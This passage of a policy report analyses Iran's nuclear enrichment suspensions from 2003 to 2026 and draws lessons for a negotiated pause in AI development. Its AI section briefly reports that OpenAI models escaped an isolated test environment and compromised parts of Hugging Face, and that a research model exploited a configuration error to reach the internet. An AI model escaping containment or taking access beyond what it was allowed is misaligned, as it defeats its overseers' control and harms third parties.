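The 5 per cent gas was harder to limit, since Iran was still producing it. Iran agreed to convert new production into oxide, and the two sides set a limit on how much gas Iran could hold at the end of the six months. Between January 2014 and the end of June 2015, Iran produced 4,293 kg of the gas and fed 4,304 kg into the conversion plant. Its stock was then 7,537 kg, down from 7,560 kg at the start, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). But the plant had produced only 260 kg of uranium as finished oxide, less than a tenth of what had gone in. The rest was presumably still in intermediate forms.

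Iran stayed within the ceiling because it applied only to gas. The freeze left the existing stock in place. Even if all of that stock was enriched to only 3.5 per cent, it contained about 180 kg of uranium-235, enough for seven bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

### Six months at a time

The 2013 text described both Iran's steps and the sanctions relief that the six powers gave in return as "voluntary measures". In the Paris Agreement, the E3 had used "voluntary" only for Iran's suspension. The Security Council's demand for a full suspension was still binding, and the IAEA noted in February 2014 that Iran's continued enrichment was contrary to it. The six powers, five of them permanent members of the Council, accepted a voluntary cap in place of a legal order that Iran had ignored for more than seven years.

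The powers also conceded in advance the point on which the 2005 talks had failed. The final settlement would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme", with limits on its size, enrichment level and stocks. When those limits expired, the powers would treat Iran like any other non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT. Iran therefore knew during the freeze that a final deal would let it enrich, although the two sides had not yet agreed how much.

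The first term was six months, renewable by mutual consent, and the parties aimed to conclude the final settlement within a year but missed that target. In July 2014 they extended the freeze to 24 November, and later to 30 June 2015. As that deadline passed they added seven days, according to the U.S. Treasury and State Department's *Guidance on the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015), and on 10 July another three. On 14 July they reached the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and extended the freeze until sanctions relief under it began, according to U.S. Treasury guidance. The Arms Control Association gives an earlier end date, 18 October 2015, when the two sides began preparing to carry out the agreement.

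The parties changed the terms when they renewed the freeze. In July 2014 Iran agreed to make 25 kg of its 20 per cent oxide into reactor fuel, which would be slower and harder to turn back into gas. It also agreed to dilute its least enriched uranium to the natural level. In November it promised to make another 35 kg into fuel, to allow twice as many visits to its centrifuge workshops, some without notice, and to give up other methods of enrichment, including lasers.

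### Payment by instalment

Iran received its main reward in cash, from its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen abroad. A White House summary, which appears in USIP's *White House* (2014), sets out how Iran would gain access to $4.2 billion over the six months:

- six payments of $550 million on fixed dates between 1 February and 20 July;
- $450 million on 1 March, once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had diluted half of the gas it had promised to dilute;
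- $450 million on 15 April, once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had diluted the rest.

All the payments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments, and Iran could not receive the last one until the final day. Iran would have lost the remaining money if it had restarted 20 per cent enrichment in April, and it could have ended its measures with most of its programme intact if the powers had stopped paying. In 2004, by contrast, Iran had closed its plants in exchange for negotiations about benefits.

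The United States and the European Union also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and precious metals. Washington lifted its restrictions on Iran's car industry for the same period and licensed spare parts for civil aircraft. The Europeans had needed American help to offer such parts in 2005. The White House valued the package at $6 billion to $7 billion and said about $100 billion of Iran's foreign reserves would stay blocked or restricted.

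The payments continued at the same monthly rate through the extensions. The July renewal gave Iran access to another $2.8 billion over four months, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), and from November it received $700 million a month. The Arms Control Association noted reports that some of the money was difficult to move to Iranian banks, so Iran may have benefited more slowly than the schedule suggests.

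### Inspectors, and one disputed centrifuge

IAEA inspectors gained daily access to Natanz, which they had visited every two weeks before the freeze, and Fordow, which they had visited weekly. Inspections at Arak increased from one every three months to one a month. Iran also let inspectors into the workshops that made rotors and assembled centrifuges, and gave them figures so they could check that new machines only replaced broken ones. Inspectors had struggled to monitor this kind of work in 2004.

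The IAEA reported on the freeze every month. A joint commission of experts from Iran, the six powers and the European Union met at least monthly to deal with problems, and passed any decisions to senior diplomats. The Tehran and Paris agreements had created no comparable body to handle disputes over what the suspension covered.

The main dispute over the plan's scope came in November 2014. The plan let Iran continue its "current enrichment R&D practices", which could mean testing new centrifuges in general or only the tests already under way. In February 2014 Iran had one IR-5 centrifuge at Natanz and had never fed gas into it. That autumn the IAEA reported that Iran had begun feeding gas into it intermittently. The State Department said the following Monday that Iran had agreed to stop, according to a Reuters report carried by the Israeli news site Ynet.

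*Update on IR-5 Centrifuge Issue* (Albright and Stricker, 2014) argued that the plan did not expressly allow the test, but acknowledged that the debate had not settled whether it was a violation. Iran had the stronger textual argument if the practice in question was testing new models, since it had been doing that for years. The parties did not need to settle the question, because when they renewed the freeze later that month, they added limits that kept Iran's advanced machines from moving to the next stage of testing.

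The Arms Control Association's item-by-item record lists no commitment that either side failed to keep. When the freeze began, the White House said it was the first time "in nearly a decade" that Iran had agreed to specific steps to stop the advance of its programme. The previous time can only have been the suspension agreed with the Europeans.

### From a cap to a halt again

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in 2018. His main complaint was its "sunsets", the dates on which its limits would expire. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. At the time of the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to an IAEA estimate in Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable*. It is unclear how much survived.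 The uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure, so a halt to enrichment would no longer be enough to keep Iran far from a weapon, and negotiators also had to deal with the stock.

In 2026 negotiators returned to the idea of a temporary halt. Most of the reported terms come from unnamed officials or from drafts that journalists described, and no government has published a full text.

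| Date | Proposal | Halt to enrichment | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Geneva | Iran's | Up to about five years | Diluted inside Iran |
| April, Islamabad | American | 20 years | Removed from Iran |
| April, Islamabad | Iran's | Up to five years | Diluted inside Iran, with monitoring |
| June | Reported framework | 15 to 20 years | Disposal under inspectors |
| November | Pakistani-Qatari | None, with a limit of 3.67 per cent | Diluted, possibly with a third country's help |

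### Five years or twenty

Iran made its five-year offer in Geneva in February 2026. According to ABS News Service's *US Iran Negotiations Pivot on Length of Nuclear Suspension* (2026), those talks convinced Trump that it was time to go to war. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

During a ceasefire in April, Vice President J.D. Vance led the American delegation to talks in Islamabad. The United States proposed a halt of 20 years "at a minimum with all kinds of other restrictions", according to a source quoted in Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). It also wanted Iran to send all its highly enriched uranium abroad. Iran offered a "single digit" number of years, which the ABS account puts at up to five, and would only dilute the uranium at home under monitoring. Vance left without an agreement. He said Washington needed an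 "affirmative commitment" that Iran would not seek a nuclear weapon, according to Michigan Public's *No Deal* (2026).

The two accounts differ on scope. Axios describes a moratorium on uranium enrichment, while the ABS report describes a suspension of "all nuclear activity". Taken literally, the ABS wording would also close the Bushehr power station, so it was probably a loose phrase for fuel work. However, the disputes of 2004 also began with an undefined phrase.

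Like the E3 in Paris, the Americans proposed a suspension instead of a ban, which let Iran claim that it had not given up its right to make fuel. This also moved them closer to a kind of deal that Trump had criticised, because a 20-year halt has an end date, as the JCPOA's limits did. Rob Malley, who helped negotiate the JCPOA, said that even a few years of suspension would be "superior" to what that agreement had achieved, because the JCPOA had never stopped enrichment entirely. Iran demanded the release of about $6 billion in oil revenue held in Qatar.

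Days after the Islamabad talks, Trump told the New York Post "I don't like the 20 years" because he believed Iran should never have nuclear weapons (Torre News, *Twenty-year Iran uranium enrichment moratorium not enough*, 2026). By May he was willing to accept 20 years if Iran gave a "real" guarantee, according to earlier press reports cited in Weiss's *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (2026). In April he had claimed that Iran had agreed to hand over its enriched uranium, but Iran's foreign ministry disputed his account.

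### The June memorandum

By early June the reported gap had narrowed. The Russian news site Lenta.ru's *В США раскрыли детали переговоров Вашингтона и Тегерана* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the two sides were discussing a ban of about 15 years. According to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the talks centred on limits to enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a framework that combined a 15-to-20-year halt with dismantling Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran would have had little left to restart when the halt ended, so the framework went well beyond the 2004 suspension.

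An Iranian news agency, citing a source close to the negotiators, described a different draft, which provided for 60 days of talks on the nuclear issues and on "the complete lifting" of American sanctions, according to AFP's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026). On 17 June American officials read the draft memorandum to journalists. It required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, and it would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Nuclear talks were to continue. On sanctions, the American version was much closer to the temporary relief of 2013 than to the complete lifting Iran's side had described.

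The truce did not last. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement.

### The autumn proposals

At the end of October the Saudi channel Al Arabiya described a new draft under which Iran would either send its highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or dilute it, while the United States eased sanctions and its blockade in step. An independent body would verify compliance before each phase began, and China might act as guarantor, according to Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*. Like the 2014 schedule, this phasing would have limited each side's losses if the other cheated.

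On 9 November Weiss relayed another Al Arabiya report that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent on its own territory. Inspectors would return, and Iran would receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen funds once the two sides had a deal. This would have capped enrichment, as in 2013, instead of halting it, which the Americans had sought since April.

Less than two weeks later the same channel reported that Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless the American position changed or one of the sources was wrong. The second relies on a single unnamed official, and neither specifies how long any halt would last.

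Both governments took firmer positions in public. Araghchi said on 21 November that keeping the highly enriched uranium in Iran was a red line, though he thought a "fair solution" was possible. Iranian officials had earlier mentioned diluting it under IAEA supervision. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the post Rouhani held in 2003, also refused to send it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement was if the other side would violate it two months later. Trump had said the day before that Iran wanted a deal, but not one "that's acceptable to me".

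## Why the suspensions ended

Iran and the E3 reached three understandings between October 2003 and November 2004, each broader than the one before, and Iran withdrew from the second and third. The interim freeze of 2013 was narrower and lasted until a final agreement replaced it.

| | Tehran, October 2003 | Brussels, February 2004 | Paris, November 2004 | Geneva, November 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
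| Scope | Enrichment and reprocessing, "as defined by the IAEA" | Added centrifuge assembly and testing, and parts "to the furthest extent possible" | All enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including conversion | Enrichment capped at 5 per cent, no additional centrifuges |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | "While negotiations proceed" | Six months, renewable |
| Verifier | IAEA, invited three weeks later | IAEA | IAEA, with seals and cameras | IAEA, with daily access to enrichment plants |
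| Given in return | Unwritten promise to resist referral; easier access to technology later | E3 to work for recognition at the June Board | Talks on trade, technology and security; unwritten protection from referral | $4.2 billion over six months; some sanctions suspended |
| Exit | Not stated; Iran claimed it could stop at will | Not stated | Ending the halt would end the talks | Lapsed unless both sides renewed it |
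| How it ended | Extended in Brussels after a dispute over scope | Iran withdrew in June 2004 | Iran restarted conversion in August 2005 | The JCPOA replaced it |

Iran withdrew from parts of the suspension in June 2004 and August 2005, but it kept uranium out of its centrifuges, the core of the Tehran suspension, until February 2006. The first withdrawal followed the quarrel over UF6 and a critical Board resolution. The second, the restart at Isfahan, did more damage because it ended the negotiations. The people involved still disagree about the cause, blaming European stalling, Iranian bad faith, American obstruction, politics inside Iran, or the terms of the agreements. These explanations imply different dates for Iran's decision to restart the plant, so establishing the date could help distinguish between them.

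### When Iran made the decision

Khatami was due to hand over the presidency to Ahmadinejad on 6 August 2005. On 24 July he said that Iran had stopped work at Isfahan for two months to await the European proposals and that "of course, it will not be extended", according to AFP's *Iran Will Resume Some Nuclear Work* (2005). Three days later he said that "we will definitely resume work in Isfahan" whether or not the Europeans mentioned Iran's right, and that "the ruling system" had already made the decision (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows to Restart Some Nuke Activities* (2005)). He attributed the decision to an earlier meeting of the regime's top leaders, according to AFP's *Iran To Resume Nuclear Conversion Khatami Tells EU* (2005).

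His foreign minister, Kharrazi, was more cautious after the same cabinet meeting, saying that Iran would restart the plant if the European plan "does not fulfill our views", according to Iran Watch's *Dr. Kharrazi* (2005). Kharrazi may not have wanted to reject an offer before it arrived. Either way, the outgoing government had committed itself before Ahmadinejad took office.

Mousavian puts the decision much earlier, in April, when Khamenei told Rouhani to restart the plant after reading what the French ambassador had said about the American red line. Only Mousavian's memoir links the order to the ambassador's remarks. But the Arms Control Association reported at the time that Iran began threatening to restart Isfahan in late April, and that the threats led the Europeans to propose the Geneva meeting. The April order was therefore a decision in principle, which Iran's leaders postponed when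 they agreed in Geneva to wait two more months. Neither Khatami nor Aghamohammadi said when the leaders settled on 1 August, so the choice of date may have come after the election of 24 June.

### European stalling

Iran's negotiators have argued since 2005 that the Europeans prolonged the talks to make the suspension permanent. Zarif (2005), in *An Unnecessary Crisis*, wrote that the review in March 2005 had made it evident that the E3 were "simply trying to prolong fruitless negotiations", and that they had no ideas of their own on objective guarantees to present, though Iran had repeatedly asked for them. The following year, in *Some facts and Materials On the Peaceful nuclear Program* (2006), he complained that the E3 had taken nearly five months to answer Iran's March package but would not give Iran three more weeks to study a new offer before the Security Council acted.

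The timing fits this account, since Iran's threats began about a month after the March review. Zarif's claim that the E3 altered the bargain after "massive pressure from the United States in the winter of 2005" is less convincing, because they had asked for a permanent end to enrichment in October 2004, before they signed the Paris Agreement. They did not hide this aim. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office collection of 2005 states that under a settlement Iran would obtain its nuclear fuel from abroad, as most countries with reactors do.

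Jenkins, however, told IPS that in March of that year the Europeans had not fully grasped that Iran would refuse any settlement that required it to give up enrichment. If he was right, they were waiting for Iran to give way, not playing for time for its own sake. Iran's plants stayed shut in either case, so it was hard for Tehran to tell which the Europeans were doing.

Zarif also quoted a letter that Sawers, the British negotiator, wrote to his American and European colleagues in March 2006. Sawers suggested removing the Iranian argument that the suspension was voluntary by "making the voluntary suspension a mandatory requirement" through the Security Council, which the Council did in July. Sawers wrote the letter seven months after the restart at Isfahan, so it is evidence of how Britain responded to the collapse, not of what it had planned in Paris.

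When Iran withdrew in June 2004, it complained that the E3 had failed to return its case to normal handling and had demanded too much too quickly, so stalling does not explain that withdrawal.

### Iran's use of the time

Western sceptics instead accuse Iran of playing for time. In Kane's account, Iran planned to delay a referral while it prepared its public and economy for sanctions and solved the programme's technical problems. Officials met the economic, security and political sectors in 2003 and 2004 to prepare them. The economic preparations went badly, and Rouhani admitted that "we cannot change the people's lives and the entire economy in six months".

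Iran closed the Isfahan plant in November 2004, just after the plant had begun making UF6 by the tonne, and kept it closed for more than eight months. This does not fit the sceptics' view that Iran suspended each activity only until its engineers had solved the problems with it. Nor does the halt at Natanz, which lasted longest in the work where Iran most needed practice. The suspension of 2003 and 2004, which left conversion running, fits the sceptics' view better than the suspension under the Paris Agreement does.

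The sceptics are on firmer ground about referral. Rouhani told his audience that in 2003 the United States was "at the height of its pride" and that Iran "was not yet ready to go to the UN Security Council". By the summer of 2005 Iran had less to fear. Writing that autumn, Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute traced Iran's growing confidence to four developments:

- the American entanglement in Iraq, which made an attack on Iran less likely;
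- the nationalist support that Ahmadinejad's majority indicated;
- the failure of the NPT review conference that May;
- the opposition of China, Russia and the non-aligned states to sanctions or a referral.

Three of these factors had nothing to do with who governed Iran. Together they help explain why Iran took a risk in August 2005 that it had declined to take in November 2004. Iran judged the risk correctly in the short run, because the Board did not report the case to the Security Council for another six months.

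Iran may have wanted a settlement even as it delayed referral to the Security Council. Rouhani told the same audience that he was "not very optimistic" but that the two sides might reach an accord if each would "accept something less than 100%". If the talks ended in confrontation, he said, Iran would have to choose between activating its fuel cycle under sanctions and continuing the suspension. The E3 could have tested his sincerity by accepting a small enrichment plant under inspection and seeing whether Iran kept to the limits. They never did, so what happened neither proves nor disproves it.

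### Washington's refusal

Mousavian wrote in Al-Monitor (2015) that the talks failed "principally because the United States was not willing to accept Iran's right". Straw similarly told a House of Commons committee in 2014 that he and his colleagues "got quite close" to an agreement but met resistance from "essentially the neocons in the Bush Administration" (UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*). He said he had kept warning them that they would undermine Khatami's government until it lost office. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Iran (UK Foreign Policy)*, he said they had done so partly through Bush's "axis of evil" speech, which grouped Iran with Iraq and North Korea.

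If this account is right, Iran would be expected to end the suspension soon after learning that Washington would not change its position, and a later deal would become possible once Washington did. Both things happened. Iran threatened to restart Isfahan within weeks of Nicoullaud's message, and the 2013 freeze held after the Americans accepted that a final settlement would include some enrichment. By then Rouhani was president and Zarif was his foreign minister, so some of the same Iranians were negotiating over the same demand.

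But by 2013 Iran also had a far larger enrichment programme to protect and frozen oil revenue to recover. The comparison suggests that American acceptance of enrichment was necessary for a lasting deal, but not that it would have been enough in 2005.

From March 2005 the E3 could offer American consent to Iran's application to the World Trade Organization, so it is also an exaggeration to say that Washington left them with nothing to offer. But Iran wanted enrichment, and Washington prevented the E3 from offering that. The British government opposed it too.

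Straw's account of Khatami's fall is also weak because Khatami had served two consecutive terms and could not stand again, and his allies had troubles that Washington did not cause. The Guardian Council, the conservative body that vets candidates, barred Mostafa Moin, whom Reuters' *Iran's Law on N-Fuel Cycle Approved* (2005) called the most credible reform candidate. It let him run only after Khamenei intervened.

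Iran also turned down a chance to deal with the Americans directly. Rouhani told the Iranian magazine *Mehrnameh* that Bush had authorised ElBaradei to arrange talks, and that Khamenei refused the offer when Rouhani passed it on. Iran Times quotes Rouhani as saying that "the system" had decided not to negotiate with America at that point. Khamenei's refusal left Iran dependent on Europeans who could not speak for Washington, though direct talks might also have failed over enrichment.

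### Opposition inside Iran

The suspension had powerful Iranian opponents before the Paris negotiations ended. On 31 October 2004 parliament gave first approval to a bill on nuclear technology that 238 members had signed. One of them, Haji-Baba'i, told Iranian radio that the fuel cycle and enrichment were "our red lines". Because the bill set no date, Arms Control Wonk's *Paris Negotiations Update 4* suggested that it prohibited negotiators from giving up enrichment but did not require them to resume it immediately. When asked whether the bill could force the government to resume enrichment, Mousavian said no.

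The criticism grew sharper after members of parliament saw the Paris text. Dawn's *Iranian MPs oppose accord with EU* (2004) describes a noisy session on 16 November, where the conservative Ahmad Tavakoli counted 13 precise commitments by Iran and four vague ones by the Europeans. Another deputy compared the deal to the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians, which the Islamic Republic regarded as treason. Rouhani had to defend the agreement in closed session that day and again the next.

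Ali Larijani, then one of Khamenei's representatives on the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had traded a "pearl" for a "bonbon". According to RFE/RL, he argued that European help with the World Trade Organization was a one-time favour, while the suspension was a continuing commitment. He opposed halting enrichment without first securing economic concessions. The 2013 freeze later corrected this imbalance with monthly payments.

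The conservative press attacked the suspension's lack of an end date. Hussein Shariatmadari, who represented Khamenei at the *Kayhan* newspaper, wrote that the negotiators had been "swindled". According to TerraDaily, *Jomhuri-ye Eslami* called the agreement a "cessation of uranium enrichment" presented as a long suspension. The reformist *Aftab-i Yazd* said the deal might be the best available, but called on the negotiators to explain why Iran had become the weaker party.

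Mousavian answered the critics by pointing out that Khamenei had supervised nuclear policy from the outset. Two of the loudest critics were also Khamenei's own representatives, which makes it harder to see the critics as a rival power that forced the government to act. Khamenei may have tolerated their attacks because they strengthened his negotiators, who could tell the Europeans that they had no room to concede more.

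Khamenei seems to have held firm throughout. Mousavian writes that Khamenei would accept the fullest verification and even limits on the programme. But Khamenei told Rouhani that if Iran were to give up its right to enrich, it should do so after he had died or resigned. This explains why the August offer had no chance in Tehran. But it cannot by itself explain why Iran restarted Isfahan in 2005 and not in 2004, because Khamenei had the same objection in both years. He had also become less patient, and by early 2005 he and other senior officials were openly dissatisfied with the pace of the talks, according to MEMRI, the institute where Savyon works.

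In May 2005, parliament passed a law obliging the government to develop a fuel cycle for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The Guardian Council approved it on 28 May. Nayereh Akhavan, a conservative who represented Isfahan, said that no one could now "ignore the law during negotiations with Europeans" (Sun Journal's *New Iran law requires pursuing nuclear goals* (2005)). But the law set no date for producing fuel, and Reuters reported that most analysts considered it a bargaining chip. The timing supports their view, because three days before the Guardian Council approved the law, Rouhani had agreed in Geneva to keep the plants shut for two more months. Iran kept that promise until the end of July.

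Iran's leaders would accept Mousavian's last plan only if the Europeans agreed to it before the presidential election in June. IPS inferred that Khamenei did not want either of the two leading candidates, Rafsanjani and Ahmadinejad, to take credit for a deal. If so, domestic rivalry shortened the time available to reach one, although the Europeans showed no sign of accepting a deal later either.

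Ahmadinejad's victory does more to explain the restart at Natanz than the earlier one at Isfahan. According to the Atlantic Council's *Former Iranian Negotiator Faults His Nation's Nuclear Diplomacy* (2013), Mousavian contrasts Khatami's presidency, when Iran avoided both referral and heavy sanctions, with what followed the 2005 election. He exaggerates the contrast by leaving out that his own side decided on the Isfahan restart. But Khatami had intended that restart to be a limited step. According to IRNA's *Khatami says Iran will not resume uranium enrichment for now*, he said on 27 July that Iran did not plan to resume enrichment for the time being and that negotiations would continue.

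The new president gave Rouhani's job to Larijani, who had called the Paris Agreement a bad trade. In November parliament adopted a bill to end Iran's voluntary measures, including snap inspections, if the Board sent the case to the Security Council (RFE/RL's *Iran's Parliament Adopts Tough Nuclear Bill*, 2005). Iran removed the seals at Natanz the following January without waiting for a referral. A Khatami government might also have retaliated against a referral, but it would have been less likely to break the seals beforehand.

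Iranian conservatives still use the episode as a warning. In June 2025 Abolfazl Zohrehvand, a member of parliament's national security committee, called the 2003 agreement a "strategic mistake" that Iran should not repeat, according to Iran International's *Iranian MP warns against repeating 2003 Saadabad nuclear deal*.

### Terms that left too much open

The agreements had no end date, no schedule for what Iran would receive in return, and no agreed goal. These gaps may have caused the disputes, which roughly followed the vague parts of the text. The 2003 agreement's vague wording on scope led to a year of disputes about UF6 and centrifuge parts. The Paris agreement's list of suspended activities largely ended these, leaving smaller arguments over research and construction. The main dispute then moved to duration and purpose, which the Paris text still left open.

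The two sides had not agreed how long the suspension would last, and each had its own timetable. Iranian officials expected results by 15 March 2005, about three months after the talks opened, while the Europeans regarded the March meeting as a review. The only date both sides accepted was the one they set in Geneva, the end of July or early August, but Iran counted to the start of that period and the Europeans to its end. Iran announced the restart as the period ran out. On 31 July the British Foreign Office (2005) said that full proposals would reach Iran in a week, as the ministers had agreed, and called a restart "unnecessary and damaging".

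An agreed term might not have kept Isfahan shut for longer. If the E3 had accepted the six months that Iran wanted in November 2004, the suspension would have expired on 22 May 2005. The parties would then have had to negotiate an extension, as they did in Geneva on 25 May. But with an agreed term, Iran could have extended the halt without appearing to abandon a right, and the Europeans would have had to offer something at the meeting. In 2014 the parties renewed the interim freeze twice in this way, each time adjusting the terms and continuing the payments.

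The lack of an agreed goal was harder to fix. According to the Washington Institute, Rouhani wrote in his 2011 book that Iran had been determined to control the full fuel cycle since it revived its nuclear programme in the mid-1980s. The E3 wanted Iran not to have that control. If the Paris Agreement had stated either goal, one side would not have signed. The vague phrase "objective guarantees" made the agreement possible, and the suspension and talks then lasted eight and a half months. The disagreement was therefore partly responsible for the poor design that helped cause the collapse. A schedule of benefits for Iran would have been easier to add, although Washington controlled some of what Iran most wanted.

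### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. The American and British refusal to allow any enrichment left the E3 with an offer that Khamenei would not accept. Because the suspension had no end date, the E3 could keep talking anyway, which looked to Tehran like stalling and gave Iranian critics an argument. A weaker threat of referral then made a restart less dangerous. Judging by the available dates, the dispute over enrichment made a breakdown likely, the Geneva timetable determined when it came, and the change of government made it worse.

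Some claims do conflict. Mousavian and the sceptics disagree about whether Iran would have kept to a limited programme. If Khamenei ordered the restart in April 2005, Ahmadinejad's election in June cannot have caused it. Iranian minutes of the leaders' meetings in April and July would settle whether he did, and might show whether the leaders discussed the election, the American position or the risk of referral.

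The most useful European records would be those of the E3's own discussions after the March meeting. They would show whether France and Germany wanted to negotiate on a small enrichment plant, and whether anyone asked Washington before Britain refused. If nobody asked, the American red line was partly a European assumption. Testing the sceptics' claim would require evidence from Iran's atomic energy organisation. Requests from its engineers for more time before the talks ended would support Kane's reading, while complaints that the halt was depriving them of practice would count against it.

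## What the case shows about a negotiated pause in AI development

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems paused or delayed parts of their own work, and researchers have published draft treaties for a halt that would bind states. But by the autumn the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A negotiated pause is therefore still only a proposal, and Iran's suspension shows in detail how such a bargain can work and fail. The comparisons with Iran below are this report's own.

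A pause could cover any of several activities in AI development, just as Iran's suspensions covered some of the steps between yellowcake and enriched gas and left out others. The longest and most expensive stage of making a model is pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge quantity of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Running the finished model for customers is called inference, and it uses much the same chips. Meanwhile, researchers look for better methods, increasingly with help from the models themselves.

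### Pauses and pledges by December 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training twice. In July its models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while engineers secured its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new safety requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

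In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It rolled back that promise in February 2026 when it revised its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training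 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Employees had gone further than their companies in asking for outside help. In July, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

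In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours (Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

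On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same month the White House took steps to encourage further cooperation with China and to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not limit what either country may build. Amodei welcomed these steps.

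### Draft treaties for a halt

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), which would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but chose computation as a proxy because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

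Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four focus on verification and leave the limit open, and the other four give these figures.

| Lead author | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ operations | Not given | Not given |
| Scher | 10²⁴, or 10²³ in post-training | 10²² | Oversight from 16 H100 chips |
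| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Banned above 10¹⁹ operations a second, regulated above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Banned above 10²⁰ operations a second, regulated above 10¹⁸ |

The drafts describe quite different pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 chips would reach the limit in the strictest ban in a week, while 100,000 chips would need 16 weeks to reach the limit in the loosest.

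Other proposals would use hardware to enforce the halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button", a technical and legal system to prevent training runs above a critical size. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, during which manufacturers would make only inference chips, which run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

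### Defining what stops

The ministers who met in Tehran left the IAEA to define the scope of Iran's suspension, and Iran and the Europeans then argued for a year over whether it covered UF6 and centrifuge parts. The AI companies have avoided such disputes by choosing their own scope. OpenAI's August pause covered one kind of training for models meant for release, and Anthropic's delay covers the pretraining of one model. Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the "more anodyne" word "pacing". An agreement on "pacing" would be as hard to enforce as the suspension of "enrichment-related" activities was in 2003.

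An agreement between rivals would need an exact list of banned activities, and research would be the hardest to define. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check a ban on research under a treaty like Scher's, which would let companies keep running their existing models. It deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover. That is reasonable in a paper on verification, but the same gap in a signed agreement would invite disputes like those of 2004.

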